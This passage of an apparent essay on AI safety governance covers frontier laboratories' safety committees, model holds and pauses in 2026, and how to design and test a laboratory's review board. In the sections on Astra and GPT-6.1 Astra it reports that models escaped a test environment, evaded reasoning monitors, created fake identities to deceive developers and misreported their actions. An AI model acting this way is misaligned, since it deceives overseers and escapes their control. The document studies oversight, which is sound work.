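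Biddle and colleagues argue that a company that advertises its ethics office owes the public serious answers. They treat detailed, favourable evidence as a good reason to believe that the office has power, and a refusal to answer, or a link to marketing material, as a reason to suspect ethics washing. They accept that this suspicion can be wrong, since a company might stay silent because of a lawsuit or a promise to a customer.

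Detailed answers can also mislead. A company could describe three impressive refusals and leave out 30 cases in which executives overruled the panel. Microsoft has gone further than most by publishing its criteria, the number of submissions and several worked examples. To answer the charge fully, a company would also need to publish how many projects its panel refused, how many it substantially changed and how often executives overruled it. It would also need to let an outsider check those figures against the files. Confidentiality may justify not naming a customer whose project the panel refused, but it is a poor reason to withhold the total.

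## Safety committees and model releases at frontier AI laboratories

Frontier AI laboratories are the few companies that build the most capable models. The commercial stakes can be much higher for their safety committees than for a panel reviewing one customer or one feature of a photo tool, because a company that holds back a model may lose its lead over competitors. Until 2026, the laboratories published a good deal about how their committees were meant to work but very little about what the committees had done. Then witnesses in a lawsuit described OpenAI's reviews under oath, and both OpenAI and Anthropic held back models and explained why.

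### Who reviews, who decides and who can overrule

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's leaders appoint the members of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms and choose its chair. The group recommends safeguards, and the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates decides whether to adopt them and whether to accept any remaining risk. The executives whose launch the group reviews therefore also choose its members.

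OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is made up of board members and can intervene in executives' decisions. The company set it up in May 2024 with Altman as a member. He left that September, when OpenAI made it an independent oversight committee. Its chair is Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University.

The committee gained some outside backing in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change in return for 20 concessions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that had campaigned against the restructuring, describes the safety concessions. Directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity, not the financial interests of shareholders, when they decide on safety and security. The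 committee, which belongs to the non-profit that appoints the company's directors, can require safeguards or halt a release.

This makes the committee better protected than an ordinary company panel. Google could close its external council whenever it chose, but OpenAI would risk a dispute with two states if it weakened this committee. However, the contract that defines the committee's powers is not public, and OpenAI has not explained which decisions count as "safety and security".

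Under OpenAI's framework for complying with Californian and EU rules, the board of its Irish subsidiary oversees the most serious risks for EU purposes.

Anthropic relies less on a committee. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a model's safeguards are good enough. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group with no financial stake in the company. The Trust cannot veto a release, but it elects directors, and in April 2026 its choices became a majority of the board. This gives it long-term influence over who runs Anthropic, but electing directors is a slow way to stop an imminent release.

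Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, company bodies review and approve a plan to address the risk when tests suggest that a model is close to a dangerous level of ability. The February 2025 version lists as examples an AGI Safety Council, a Responsibility and Safety Council, and a Google council for trust and compliance. It does not specify which of them must approve a given model, or who settles disagreements between them.

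| Laboratory | Who reviews | Who decides | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group, made up of staff | The chief executive or a delegate | The board's Safety and Security Committee |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Officer and staff | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board, through its ordinary power over executives |
| Google DeepMind | Internal councils | The councils approve the plan for handling the risk | Not specified |

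Of the three, only OpenAI has a board committee with a publicly stated power to halt a release.

### Two delays, by the chair's account

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, sued the company and its leaders, alleging that they had abandoned its charitable purpose. The case, *Musk v. Altman*, went to trial in California in spring 2026, and Kolter was among the witnesses.

Not For Private Gain quotes Kolter's testimony that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee had also held up a model many other times by asking for information or more data before its final review. According to Kolter, nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

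Kolter's testimony is the best public evidence that a safety committee has delayed releases at an AI laboratory. He spoke under oath about events he would know first-hand as chair. The information was also new, since in November 2025 he had declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release, citing confidentiality. A chair has some reason to present the committee as effective, but his claim of two formal delays is modest.

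The testimony leaves out most of the information needed to judge the committee's effect. The public does not know which models the committee delayed, for how long, or what OpenAI changed in the meantime. The lack of pushback could mean that executives respect the committee's authority, that the delays were short, or that the executives already had doubts about those models.

A committee's request for data can matter as much as a formal delay. Suppose that OpenAI plans to release a model on Thursday, and on Monday its safety committee notices that staff ran the biological weapons tests on an earlier version. If the committee asks for new results and they take ten days, OpenAI postpones the release until they arrive. British studies are held up in a similar way while researchers answer an ethics committee's provisional opinion. The request may lead to stronger safeguards if the new results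 are worse, but it changes only the release date if they are the same.

### Models that missed the older board

Two other witnesses spoke about the Deployment Safety Board, an earlier body that OpenAI shared with Microsoft, its largest investor. Both companies were supposed to get the board's approval before deploying a sufficiently capable model.

Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee who had worked on preparing for more advanced AI, testified that Microsoft had used a version of GPT-4 in India, through its Bing search engine, before the board had reviewed it. Campbell did not think this model was very dangerous, but wanted OpenAI to have processes that people reliably followed before its models became more powerful. In 2024, Microsoft had first denied to the *New York Times* that the Indian test used GPT-4, then confirmed that it did.

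Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified in a recorded deposition that Altman had told her the company's lawyers had decided a different model did not need to go through the board. She said this was not true.

The Indian test is the better supported of the two cases because Microsoft confirmed it, while Murati's evidence is one person's sworn account of what a colleague said. Both cases concern the same weakness. A board can influence only the models that somebody sends to it, and the person who decides whether a model needs review may also want to release it.

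Both cases predate OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, so they aren't evidence about it, but they show why a count of the committee's delays could be misleading. If staff had released a third model without telling the committee, Kolter could not have included it.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

A laboratory can also bind itself to a rule in advance. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, committed the company to pausing the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind the models' abilities. In principle, test results would trigger the pause, so nobody would need to win an argument for it at the time of release.

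Anthropic gave up that commitment in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who was then the Responsible Scaling Officer, told *Time* that stopping would not help anyone if competitors carried on. Under the new policy, Anthropic publishes regular reports on the risks of its models and sets safety goals that it makes public. It would still delay development in narrower circumstances, if it believed both that it was ahead of its competitors and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

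Kaplan's argument is partly persuasive. If Anthropic stopped alone, a less careful company might take the lead, and the world would be no safer. A rule that the company expected to break under pressure would also be worth little. But the promise mattered most in the situation Kaplan described, when competitors were continuing and the company would be tempted to join them.

The change also shows how much weaker a company's rule is than a legal one such as the Common Rule, which a university cannot rewrite. Anthropic's board can change the Responsible Scaling Policy after consulting the Trust, so the policy binds the company only as long as the board wants to keep it.

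In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. This is a weaker safeguard than the 2023 promise, because an outsider can check whether a model has passed a test but not what a company's leaders believe.

### Mythos Preview

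Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not offer it to the public, even though it had dropped the promise two months earlier. The model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave selected companies and organisations access so that they could find and repair flaws in their software before attackers had a similar tool.

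Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that Amodei later said Anthropic had held Mythos back for four months for safety. The restriction changed who got the model and when, because the partners were already using it while everyone else waited.

Anthropic restricted Mythos because of what it learned from testing the model's hacking ability. The company wrote in its technical report on the model that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required the restriction, so it made this decision at its own discretion. There is no public evidence that the board or the Trust asked for the restriction.

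Anthropic also spent 24 hours checking an early version of Mythos for misaligned behaviour, meaning actions that its developers did not intend, before its own staff could use the model widely. For Astra, OpenAI later introduced a similar evaluation that a model must pass before internal use, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). Checks like these cover internal use, which a review of public releases would miss.

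### The government's order in June

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July, as *Lawfare*, a publication on law and national security, reported in October.

This withdrawal has a much clearer cause than any voluntary hold, because Anthropic was already supplying the models and wanted to continue when the government made it stop for 19 days. No internal committee is publicly known to have stopped a frontier model that its company was already selling. The order is evidence that the department had the power to stop the supply, but not that it was right to do so.

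Government requests are harder to classify. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6, the generation before Astra, because the government asked it to. A company that has just seen a competitor lose two models may treat a request much like an order. The June withdrawal could also have affected later decisions at both laboratories, even when no official was involved. If executives expect the government to intervene, they may delay a model themselves and describe the delay as voluntary.

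### Astra's slow release

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The company paused some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks while it isolated its training systems better and expanded monitoring. It held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted the biggest on 28 August.

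Meanwhile, staff were testing how well Astra could attack computer systems. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers during training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code on web pages. During this test, Astra found two flaws that nobody had reported and used them in an attack.

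OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it worked on safeguards. It compared the results with GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused harmful hacking requests written to get around its safeguards | 59% | 91.5% |
| Tried to break into surrounding systems when given a very hard task | 56% of tests | None |

OpenAI also added monitoring that can stop a task if Astra seems to be acting without authorisation, and initially limited access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. It released the model on 3 September. As well as delaying the release, OpenAI had limited what users could do with the model and what it could do on its own.

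The incident led to the training pause. Astra was not involved in the incident, and the capability tests and unfinished safeguards explain most of its delay. OpenAI mentions no committee in its explanation. If the company followed its own framework, the Safety Advisory Group made recommendations about Astra, but it is not known whether the group asked for anything the executives had not already planned.

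In its safety overview, OpenAI reported that its model Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning, which staff monitor for signs of bad behaviour. When testers instructed Astra to evade the monitors during sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI released the model anyway, partly because it broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or a delegate was responsible for deciding whether to accept that risk, and the board committee could have objected.

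Less than four weeks later, however, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Astra, which OpenAI had called its most aligned model to date, carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). The model created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to post comments disputing accurate security reviews.

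This is a reason to be cautious about any committee that relies on its company's tests, because members could read every result carefully and still miss a danger that the tests did not cover. It does not prove that OpenAI was wrong to release Astra, since the model often seemed to know it was in a simulation and may behave differently elsewhere.

On 20 September, another incident prompted OpenAI to pause training again. A research model had gained limited access to the internet. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the pause covered the training and evaluation of its most capable models and lasted until 1 October.

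### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release an improved version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. On 28 September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had cancelled it, and OpenAI confirmed the cancellation the same day.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked without checking with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026) adds that the model did not tell people about actions it had or had not taken. Jain described a trade-off in training, in which a model that stays strictly within its task may give up at the first obstacle, while one that persists may overstep.

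OpenAI is known to have shelved the model because of test results. Its researchers had raised concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), so staff clearly played a part. Jackson describes the decision as "seemingly unilateral", meaning that the company apparently made it without the government. It is not publicly known whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended the decision or the board committee insisted on it.

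Fazl Barez, who leads an AI governance programme at the University of Oxford, welcomed OpenAI's decision to halt the rollout but wanted a way to find out how the company had made it. Barez also called for independent oversight, so that such choices would not depend only on a company's voluntary process (Science Media Centre, *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*).

OpenAI blocked this version of the model but planned to use the same base model for later versions while it worked on the failings. The decision is therefore closer to a research committee's unfavourable opinion than to a permanent ban.

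Jackson was unconvinced that the cancellation was a publicity stunt, as some people suspected because a model too dangerous to release sounds impressive. OpenAI had to cancel the model just before its annual developer conference, some users were promising to switch to Anthropic, and investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models.

A more serious doubt is that OpenAI might have held the model back even without safety staff, because customers do not want an agent that misreports its own work. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, told the Science Media Centre that nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car with brakes that sometimes fail. The comparison supports OpenAI's decision, but a carmaker would keep that car off the market for ordinary commercial and legal reasons, so the decision may be weak evidence of the influence of OpenAI's committees.

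### Anthropic's November delays

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed several things. Some headlines ran them together, but there were three separate holds.

- Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect and block dangerous requests.
- It had limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls.
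- It had postponed the pretraining of its next model, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks.

*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation of the first two, that the classifiers were not yet at the standard more capable models require. The known cause of the paused releases is therefore test results, or at least Anthropic's assessment of its safeguards.

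*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the six-week delay applied to pretraining. Amodei wanted the time mainly to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy it. He said that neither a security incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the delay. Anthropic would extend it if progress by January was not good enough.

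Executives are the only known decision-makers in all three cases. News reports of the essay do not mention a request from the board or the Trust, and no government order is known. Anthropic had recently given outside evaluators, including the research organisation METR, much the same access to its models as employees have. These evaluators could eventually help outsiders check such explanations, but nothing indicates that they caused these delays.

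How much the delays hurt Anthropic is disputed. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). The company had been trading publicly for less than two weeks, and investors may have been reacting to something else. Still, the rise makes it harder to argue that the delay only hurt the company.

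Anthropic backed the announcement by reassigning staff. It had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. These moves are better evidence of a change in priorities than a start date for pretraining, because nobody outside the company knows when pretraining would otherwise have begun.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is sceptical more generally. Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the laboratories closely, thinks that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, sometimes does not, and sometimes has little choice, for reasons that are not obvious. For example, a shortage of computing power could delay a training run that the company wanted to start. There is no evidence that this happened in November, but an announcement by the chief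 executive cannot rule out such an explanation.

### What is known about each cause

| Hold | Known cause | Known role of a committee or board |
|---|---|---|
| Two delays at OpenAI, before the 2026 trial | Formal requests from the board's committee, for reasons that are not public | Requested both, by Kolter's account |
| Mythos Preview, April | Tests of its hacking ability | None known |
| Withdrawal of two Anthropic models, June | Order from the US Commerce Department | None known |
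| OpenAI's two-week training pause, summer | The Hugging Face incident | None known |
| Astra's slowed release, August and September | Capability tests and unfinished safeguards | None known |
| OpenAI's second training pause, September | A research model's access to the internet | None known |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Alignment tests | None known |
| Anthropic's paused general releases, November | Misuse classifiers below the company's standard | None known |
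| Anthropic's limited internal use, November | Need for more testing, monitoring and controls | None known |
| Anthropic's delayed pretraining, November | Executives' wish for better security and alignment | None known |

Kolter testified before OpenAI's summer and autumn holds, so the two delays in the first row are separate from those holds. These two are the only delays that anyone has publicly credited to a safety committee, and almost nothing else is known about them. The well-documented holds have no known link to a committee.

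This is only weak evidence that committees were unimportant in the later cases, because companies explain delays to the public by describing a danger and don't publish committee minutes. The Safety Advisory Group may have recommended that OpenAI cancel GPT-6.1 Astra, and an executive may simply have agreed.

A committee can also cause a hold through a requirement it set long before. Suppose that in January a committee insists that every model be tested for deception and that none scoring above 5% be released. In September a model scores 12%, and an executive cancels the release without calling a meeting. The test result is the immediate cause, but the company would have released the model if the committee had not demanded the test. Finding such cases would require knowing who proposed the test and the limit, and whether anyone resisted them.

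Committee minutes can also record a recommendation that changed nothing, because an executive had already decided to cancel the release before asking for the committee's opinion. Incidents make it even harder to judge a committee's influence. Hugging Face had gone to law enforcement after the break-in there, and almost any company in OpenAI's position would have paused something.

### The criticism of OpenAI's committee

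The delays that Kolter described show that OpenAI's board committee has used its power. Not For Private Gain welcomed the delays in its September 2026 assessment but doubted that the committee was independent or well equipped enough to oversee a company like OpenAI.

The first concern is that every director of the non-profit except Kolter was also a director of the company it oversees. Under the agreements with the two states, OpenAI had a year to appoint a second director who would sit only on the non-profit's board. After ten months it had not done so, but it had appointed two people to both boards, David Vélez and Robin Vince, who run companies that are prominent customers of OpenAI.

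Safety committee members who are also company directors hear about the company's plans early, but they may have to approve a commercial plan in one role and stop it in the other. The rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions formally addresses this conflict. Outsiders cannot easily check whether directors follow it, because a director worried about revenue can always argue that a launch serves the mission. Medical research boards face similar pressures when the institution that wants a study also appoints the reviewers.

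The coalition also points out that the committee's members are part-time. The non-profit has hired people for its grants and general operations, but there is no public sign of staff who help the committee with oversight. Without such staff, the members must rely on OpenAI's employees for test results and advice on which ones to worry about. They can ask for more data, as Kolter said they often did, but only if they know enough to notice what is missing. OpenAI may have given the committee unannounced help, so this criticism is partly about secrecy.

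There were warning signs for weeks before the Hugging Face incident, and staff decided to continue testing. It is not known whether anyone told the committee. If the committee was told and took no action, its judgement was at fault, and more staff might help. If it was not told, it had the power to halt a release but did not know about a danger that arose before any release. Fixing that would require a rule about what employees must report.

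OpenAI says the committee is overseeing the company's investigation of the incident. That is an appropriate task, but a committee that learns of a problem only afterwards cannot prevent it. The power to delay public releases would not have helped, because the models were being tested inside the company.

OpenAI and its critics also disagree about the company's written rules. OpenAI had promised to update its Preparedness Framework before any model reached the Critical level, but when it gave Astra that rating, it had not updated the framework since April 2025. Staff therefore had to work out safeguards as they went along. In August, OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework, and it slowed some of its training in the meantime.

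According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's newer Frontier Governance Framework is weaker than its older framework in several respects. For example, the older one commits the company to working with outside testers, while under the newer one it "may" ask for their input. OpenAI replies, in effect, that the newer framework exists to meet legal requirements, and that it will keep using the older one where its own practices go further. Both descriptions are accurate. However, breaching the newer framework can lead to penalties under California law, so the stricter promises in the older one are harder for outsiders to enforce.

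The public evidence suggests that the committee has real authority and has used it, but critics have good reason to doubt that it learns of problems in time. OpenAI could easily answer part of this criticism in the annual report on its mission, which its agreements with the states require it to publish. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to include in that report when and how the committee delayed models and what staff told the committee before the incident. OpenAI could start by naming the two delayed models and stating how long each was delayed.

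## How to design and test an AI laboratory's review board

An AI laboratory designing a review board can start from Stanford University's, which has reviewed the social risks of AI research since 2020. The people who run the review have published an evaluation of its first year.

Stanford's Ethics and Society Review deals with harms that American IRBs leave aside. Stanford HAI (2024) describes researchers who planned a program to predict which chemicals are toxic. Someone could misuse it to find new poisons, but under the Common Rule, IRBs are not supposed to consider the long-range effects of applying a study's findings. Of the 22 countries that *International scope of biomedical research ethics review* (2024) compares, only the United States forbids ethics committees to weigh such effects.

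### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Researchers who apply for a grant from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, must describe the risks their project poses to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world, and explain how their design will reduce them. HAI judges the proposals on their merits, then sends the ones it wants to fund to a panel of academics from fields such as medicine, philosophy and computer science. It releases no money until the panel has finished its review.

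Two panel members read each proposal, one from the proposal's broad field and one from another. They write comments and privately score their concern from 1 to 5. The panel meets to discuss the most worrying proposals and decides which teams must reply. The first comments are anonymous, and the panel's chairs handle the replies, which protects relations between colleagues. If a reply is not good enough, the chairs ask for another or arrange a meeting. The panel then recommends for or against funding, but HAI makes the decision.

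*ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) reports on the first 41 proposals. The panel asked for replies from all six teams seeking large grants and from 10 of the 35 seeking small ones. Three of those 10 went through more than one round. The panel eventually supported every proposal, although at least one member had wanted to veto several.

One team was developing a way to sense stress at work, which an employer could use to spy on staff. The panel asked for design features that would prevent this. The team eventually promised to explain its privacy protections, and why they matter, in every paper from the project, but this may not have changed the sensor itself. A team building AI tutors accepted a stronger condition by agreeing to design the system on the assumption that a teacher is in the room.

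### What the evaluation found

The evaluators surveyed the lead researchers on the 35 small grants and received answers from 23 projects. Of those who answered, 58% said the review had influenced the design of their project, rising to 67% among those who had to reply to the reviewers. All were willing to submit a project again, though 37% of those who had not needed to reply would only do so if HAI required it.

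The share of projects that changed is probably lower than 58%. If none of the 12 projects that didn't answer changed, it would be about 38%. In interviews with 16 researchers, only four could name a concrete change they had made. Two of those changes were significant, including one team's plan to rebuild its research around privacy. Six others expected the review to influence their project later, five thought it had changed nothing, and one had already collected the data that the panel was worried about.

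Nobody recorded the researchers' plans before the review, so the evaluation relies on their own accounts of what changed. A few applied to HAI partly because of the review and may have been unusually careful even without it. Grantees also had some reason to be polite about a process tied to their funding, although the interviewers came from outside the panel and promised confidentiality.

The interviews revealed an effect that doesn't appear in decision letters. One engineer said the team decided to spend two hours thinking of bad uses for its technology because it didn't want to be embarrassed in front of the panel.

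By November 2024 the panel had reviewed over 160 proposals, worth more than $67 million in research funding. According to Stanford HAI's update, researchers now get a template with common risks and questions because many have no ethics training. If no feasible safeguard is enough, the panel tells the team why and informs the funder. The update doesn't include the number of such cases or the number of projects that changed.

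### When the reviewers lose their hold

Stanford's panel has the most influence before HAI releases funding. AI conferences show what can go wrong once reviewers have nothing left to withhold. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) studied papers that reviewers at ICLR, a large AI conference, had flagged for ethical concerns. It traced 446 papers that were rejected by or withdrawn from the conference and later submitted elsewhere.

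| What the authors changed in response to the concern | Papers |
|---|---|
| Nothing visible | 217 (49%) |
| Mainly the wording | 153 (34%) |
| Methods, procedures or both | 76 (17%) |

The last group includes authors who removed personal identifiers from their data or added safety tests. Nishi and colleagues also read 25 review histories in full and found that authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left those concessions out of the next version.

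The study misses projects that authors abandoned because of a flag, and some of the 76 papers may have changed for other reasons. Conferences also review papers after most of the work is finished, so rejecting a paper keeps it out of the conference but doesn't undo the research. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) reports that NeurIPS, another large conference, sent 13 papers to ethics advisers in 2020, then rejected four of them and accepted seven on condition of changes.

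An AI laboratory could withhold computing power instead of grant money. The board would review a large training run before it begins, while developers can still easily change the data. Nobody knows exactly what the model will be able to do then, so the board would have to review it again before staff use it widely and before the public release.

### Inside or outside the company

Schuett and colleagues list the main choices in designing a board: its responsibilities, legal form, members, decision rules and resources. They make few general recommendations because so much depends on the company. Studies of research and hospital committees can help with several of these choices.

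A board inside the company can get information more easily, but senior managers can close it. A board in a separate legal body can have a contract that makes its decisions binding. Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on Facebook and Instagram posts, is set up this way. Meta pays into a trust several years in advance, and the trust funds the company that contracts with the board's members, although Meta appoints the trustees.

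A legally separate board can still depend on its customers, as independent IRBs do, because a drug company can take its next trial elsewhere. An outside board for AI might depend on them more, because there are few frontier laboratories. If it had three clients paying equal fees, it would lose a third of its income when one left. Paying the board in advance reduces this dependence. A rule like Basel's, which bars applicants from choosing their own ethics committee, would reduce it further, but someone other than the laboratories would have to assign the boards.

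The most practical review board for model releases probably combines a small internal staff who see everything with outside members whom executives can't dismiss.

### Members

Schuett and colleagues suggest that a special committee choose the board's first members, who would then choose their own successors. The company should be able to remove a member for reasons such as breaking the board's code of conduct, but never for a decision it dislikes.

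Appointing outsiders doesn't guarantee them influence. *Aligning clinical research ethics with community-engaged and participatory research* (Eder, 2023) cites studies of academic health centres in which outside and non-scientist members of IRBs felt ill prepared and not respected. At the National Institutes of Health, by contrast, 28 non-scientists said they contributed actively and others listened. A laboratory could ask its outside members to write down their concerns before the engineers speak, which would at least make it harder for the outsiders to defer to the engineers.

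The IRB rule that members with a conflict of interest step aside would not work well at a laboratory whose employees own shares in it. They would all have a stake in every major release, so nobody would be left to decide. The people who decide should therefore own no shares in the company, even if employees advise them.

Recruiting members for a review board is hard because few people have the right expertise. Part-time members may lack the time to assess a complicated model. Axon's former board had only two official meetings a year, and each member received $5,000 a year plus $5,000 per meeting. Members of Meta's Oversight Board reportedly earn six-figure sums for part-time work.

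### Information and resources

A company can mislead its board by withholding test results, delivering them late or burying them in a long document. Schuett and colleagues recommend that boards get information from several sources, including internal auditors and trusted employees. Some members could also attend project meetings, and the board could act as a contact point for whistleblowers.

Many hospital conflicts never reach the ethics service, even though staff are free to call it, so a laboratory needs automatic triggers for review as well as voluntary referrals. For example, it could refer every training run above a certain size to the board and require staff to report any serious incident within a day.

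A model has no fixed protocol for the board to read, so the board also needs the right to order new tests and to choose outsiders to run some of them. Schuett and colleagues warn that these tests may be expensive and repeat checks the company has already paid for. For a frontier model, the repetition is probably worth the expense, as the UK AI Security Institute's tests of Astra suggest.

All this costs more than reading protocols. Meta's Oversight Board has had a budget of $20 million a year, and the Policing Project did research and drafted reports for Axon's board. A laboratory's board would need engineers and a reserve of computing time that executives can't take back when demand is high.

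### The power to stop a release

A company that has agreed by contract to follow an outside board's decisions can still launch a product the board rejects. Schuett and colleagues point out that the worst legal consequence is liability for breach of contract. If the board is part of the company, its decisions are very difficult to make legally binding. Members can still publish their objections or resign, and employees can threaten to leave.

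The Reddit experiment in Zurich shows how weak advice is when researchers want to go ahead. Advice from hospital ethics committees has probably shortened some patients' treatment, but the families and doctors in those cases often needed help with a dispute. An executive who has promised investors a launch may not want help. Binding power is therefore more useful at a laboratory than at a hospital, but it doesn't improve a board's judgement. Coast IRB, for example, approved the fictitious surgical device even though it had the power to refuse it.

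A delay can harm an AI laboratory far more than it harms most research teams. A laboratory that releases a model a month late may lose customers to a competitor, while little is lost if a study of knee exercises starts a month late. Wrongly approving a model can also do more damage than wrongly approving most studies.

A reasonable compromise would let the board stop a release for 30 days, and only the company's directors could overrule it. Schuett and colleagues suggest requiring the directors to reach the same voting majority as the board. The directors could also be required to give written reasons, which the company would publish once it was safe.

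The voting rule matters too. Suppose a board has 12 members and needs a two-thirds majority to act. Five objections are enough to stop a release that needs the board's approval, but eight are needed to stop one that goes ahead unless the board blocks it. Research on people can't begin without approval, and a laboratory should apply the same default to its most capable models.

An AI laboratory's review board can't easily copy research committees' rules on changes made after approval. English research committees have 35 days to respond to a substantial modification, which would be unworkable for a model that developers update every week. The board could agree in advance which changes bring a model back for review, such as new tools, a weaker safeguard or a test score above a set limit. A single member could approve minor changes, as in expedited IRB review, and send anything doubtful to the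 full board.

### How American health authorities have tried to measure IRBs

A sensible design may still fail, so a laboratory has to test its board. American health authorities have been trying to work out how to test IRBs. In 2023 GAO recommended that HHS bring people together to examine possible methods, including having other boards audit an IRB's meetings, surveying participants, and testing a board's judgement with invented studies, called mock protocols.

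OHRP, the HHS office for research protections, asked an advisory committee what makes a good institutional review board (IRB). The committee borrowed a definition in which a good IRB has well-trained members who deliberate carefully and don't impose needless burdens on researchers (SACHRP, 2023). This definition covers how a board should work, and a board could meet it without making any study safer.

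The committee then considered what inspectors could measure. Training and accreditation are easy to check, but the committee called them surrogates for what matters. Preventing harm is closer to an IRB's purpose, though the committee thought it would be hard to measure without a randomised trial or some other way to isolate the board's effect. For the short term, it recommended more money for inspections, peer review and training, while accepting that these were only proxies.

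SACHRP also warned that boards might start "teaching to the standard", like schools that concentrate on whatever the government tests. If executives at an AI company judged the board by how many safeguards it required, members could easily raise the count by requiring trivial ones.

HHS later held a webinar on four methods that experts had repeatedly mentioned. Its summary of the webinar, *On Differing Approaches to Measuring and Ensuring IRB Effectiveness*, reports that there were still no validated measures. GAO lists its recommendation as partially addressed and records no steps after June 2024.

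Since then the government has lost much of its capacity to do this work. HHS closed the advisory committee in March 2025. The campaign group Public Citizen reports that OHRP had about 10 staff that spring, down from about 40 at full strength. Arnold Ventures' *Institutional Review Board (IRB) Accountability and Oversight* calls on Congress to make HHS develop measures that include the protection of patients.

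Outside government, the main effort is the Consortium to Advance Effective Research Ethics Oversight (AEREO), which specialists in research ethics and oversight launched in May 2018. AEREO's *Effectiveness vs Efficiency* argues that the speed of a review shows nothing about how well it works, and that researchers should examine what happens after a study is approved.

According to AEREO's *Current Projects* (2026), its work this autumn includes studies of how institutions collect participants' experiences and how IRBs use outside experts. AEREO is also developing a system of precedent for IRBs and scheduled a November meeting on reform. These projects could improve review, but they don't directly measure what researchers would have done without it.

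A laboratory is better placed to measure whether its review board changes deployment decisions because it controls the projects and the records. It can write down what it intends to do before the board sees the plan.

### Six tests for a laboratory's board

No single test covers everything, and people can game all of them.

| Test | What it can detect | What it misses | How people could game it |
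|---|---|---|---|
| A log of intended and actual decisions | Plans that changed during review | Ideas that people dropped before writing them down | A team logs a careless plan it never meant to carry out |
| A second panel reviews a sample | Verdicts that depend on who is on the panel | Mistakes that both panels make | The panels compare notes, or managers pick easy cases |
| Test submissions with known faults | Whether the board notices those faults | Dangers that nobody thought to include | Someone warns the board |
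| Staggered introduction across teams | The overall effect of review, including deterrence | Effects on rare, major releases | Teams rush projects out before review begins |
| Tracking after launch | Safeguards that lapse and harms the board missed | Harms that nobody reports | A team follows the wording of a condition but ignores its purpose |
| Outside audit of the log | Missing or altered entries | Decisions that people made only in conversation | The company picks a friendly auditor |

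### A log of ten decisions

The team needs to make two log entries before the review, one when it starts planning and one just before it submits the project, after lawyers and security staff have made their demands. Each entry gives the planned release date, the users and the safeguards, and the software then locks the entry. After the launch or cancellation, someone outside the team records what the company did. That person can use the categories from Nishi and colleagues to distinguish changes in wording from changes in the project.

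The ten entries below are invented.

| Project | Plan just before review | Board's verdict | What the company did | Effect of the board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Chatbot update | Release on Monday | Approve | Released it on Monday | None |
| 2. Coding agent | Release to all customers | Approve if it asks before deleting files | Added the question and released it | Reshaped |
| 3. Frontier model | Release on 1 March | Hold until staff repeat the biology tests on the final version | Repeated the tests and released it on 15 March | Delayed |
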